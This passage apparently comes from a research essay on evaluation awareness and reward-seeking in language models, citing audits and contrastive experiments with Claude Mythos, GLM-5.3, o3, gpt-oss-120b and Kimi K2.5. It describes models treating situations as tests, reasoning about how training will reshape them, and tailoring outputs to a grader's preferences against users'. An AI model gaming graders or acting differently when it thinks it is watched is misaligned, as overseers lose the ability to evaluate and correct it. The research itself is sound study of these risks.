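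Anthropic's own figures for the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2 point in the same direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored the results. The judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. A judge's opinion that a belief affected a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the belief.

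Beliefs about training can also lead a model away from what it expects training to reward. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts in which the language model GLM-5.3 reasons, unprompted, that training might reinforce what it does now. Sometimes it takes into account what kind of agent it wants to be later. This is situational awareness in the full sense, because the model connects its present action with a change to itself, and it resembles the trash-collecting robot that avoids the button. Such a model might show no gap in the grader's favour, despite having more information about its training than many reward-seekers. The transcripts don't establish that the reasoning changed what GLM-5.3 did.

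### Using a model of the grader and needing one

The contrastive experiments show that some trained models use a representation of the grader. The late o3 checkpoint and the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b must have distinguished the grader's preferences from those of the users and the leadership, connected them to the task, and let them affect the result. A model with only well-rewarded habits would not be expected to respond to the documents in this way.

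These experiments don't establish how good the models' representations are, because the researchers supplied the beliefs and the models didn't have to work out what a grader rewards. This information is useful to a system that pursues reward because it can change which answer is best, but a system may be able to use the information once it has it and still be poor at finding it. The models also didn't need a detailed account of how the grader reaches its scores, since the belief that "the grader likes single quotation marks" was enough.

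These experiments do not show that the models' competence depended on representing a grader. They changed what models believed and measured which style the models wrote in or whether they kept a promise. Højmark and colleagues needed a special method to tell a reward-seeker from a model that follows its developers' intentions, because the two behave identically, and earn the same reward, wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To show that competence required the representation, researchers would have to prevent a model from forming it and find that no amount of other training made up the difference.

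The unmodified Kimi K2.5 might even be competent without seeking reward. It could write working Python, but its average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was only 2 percentage points, and zero against users. However, the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and a model from another company may have had no reason to treat them as relevant to itself.
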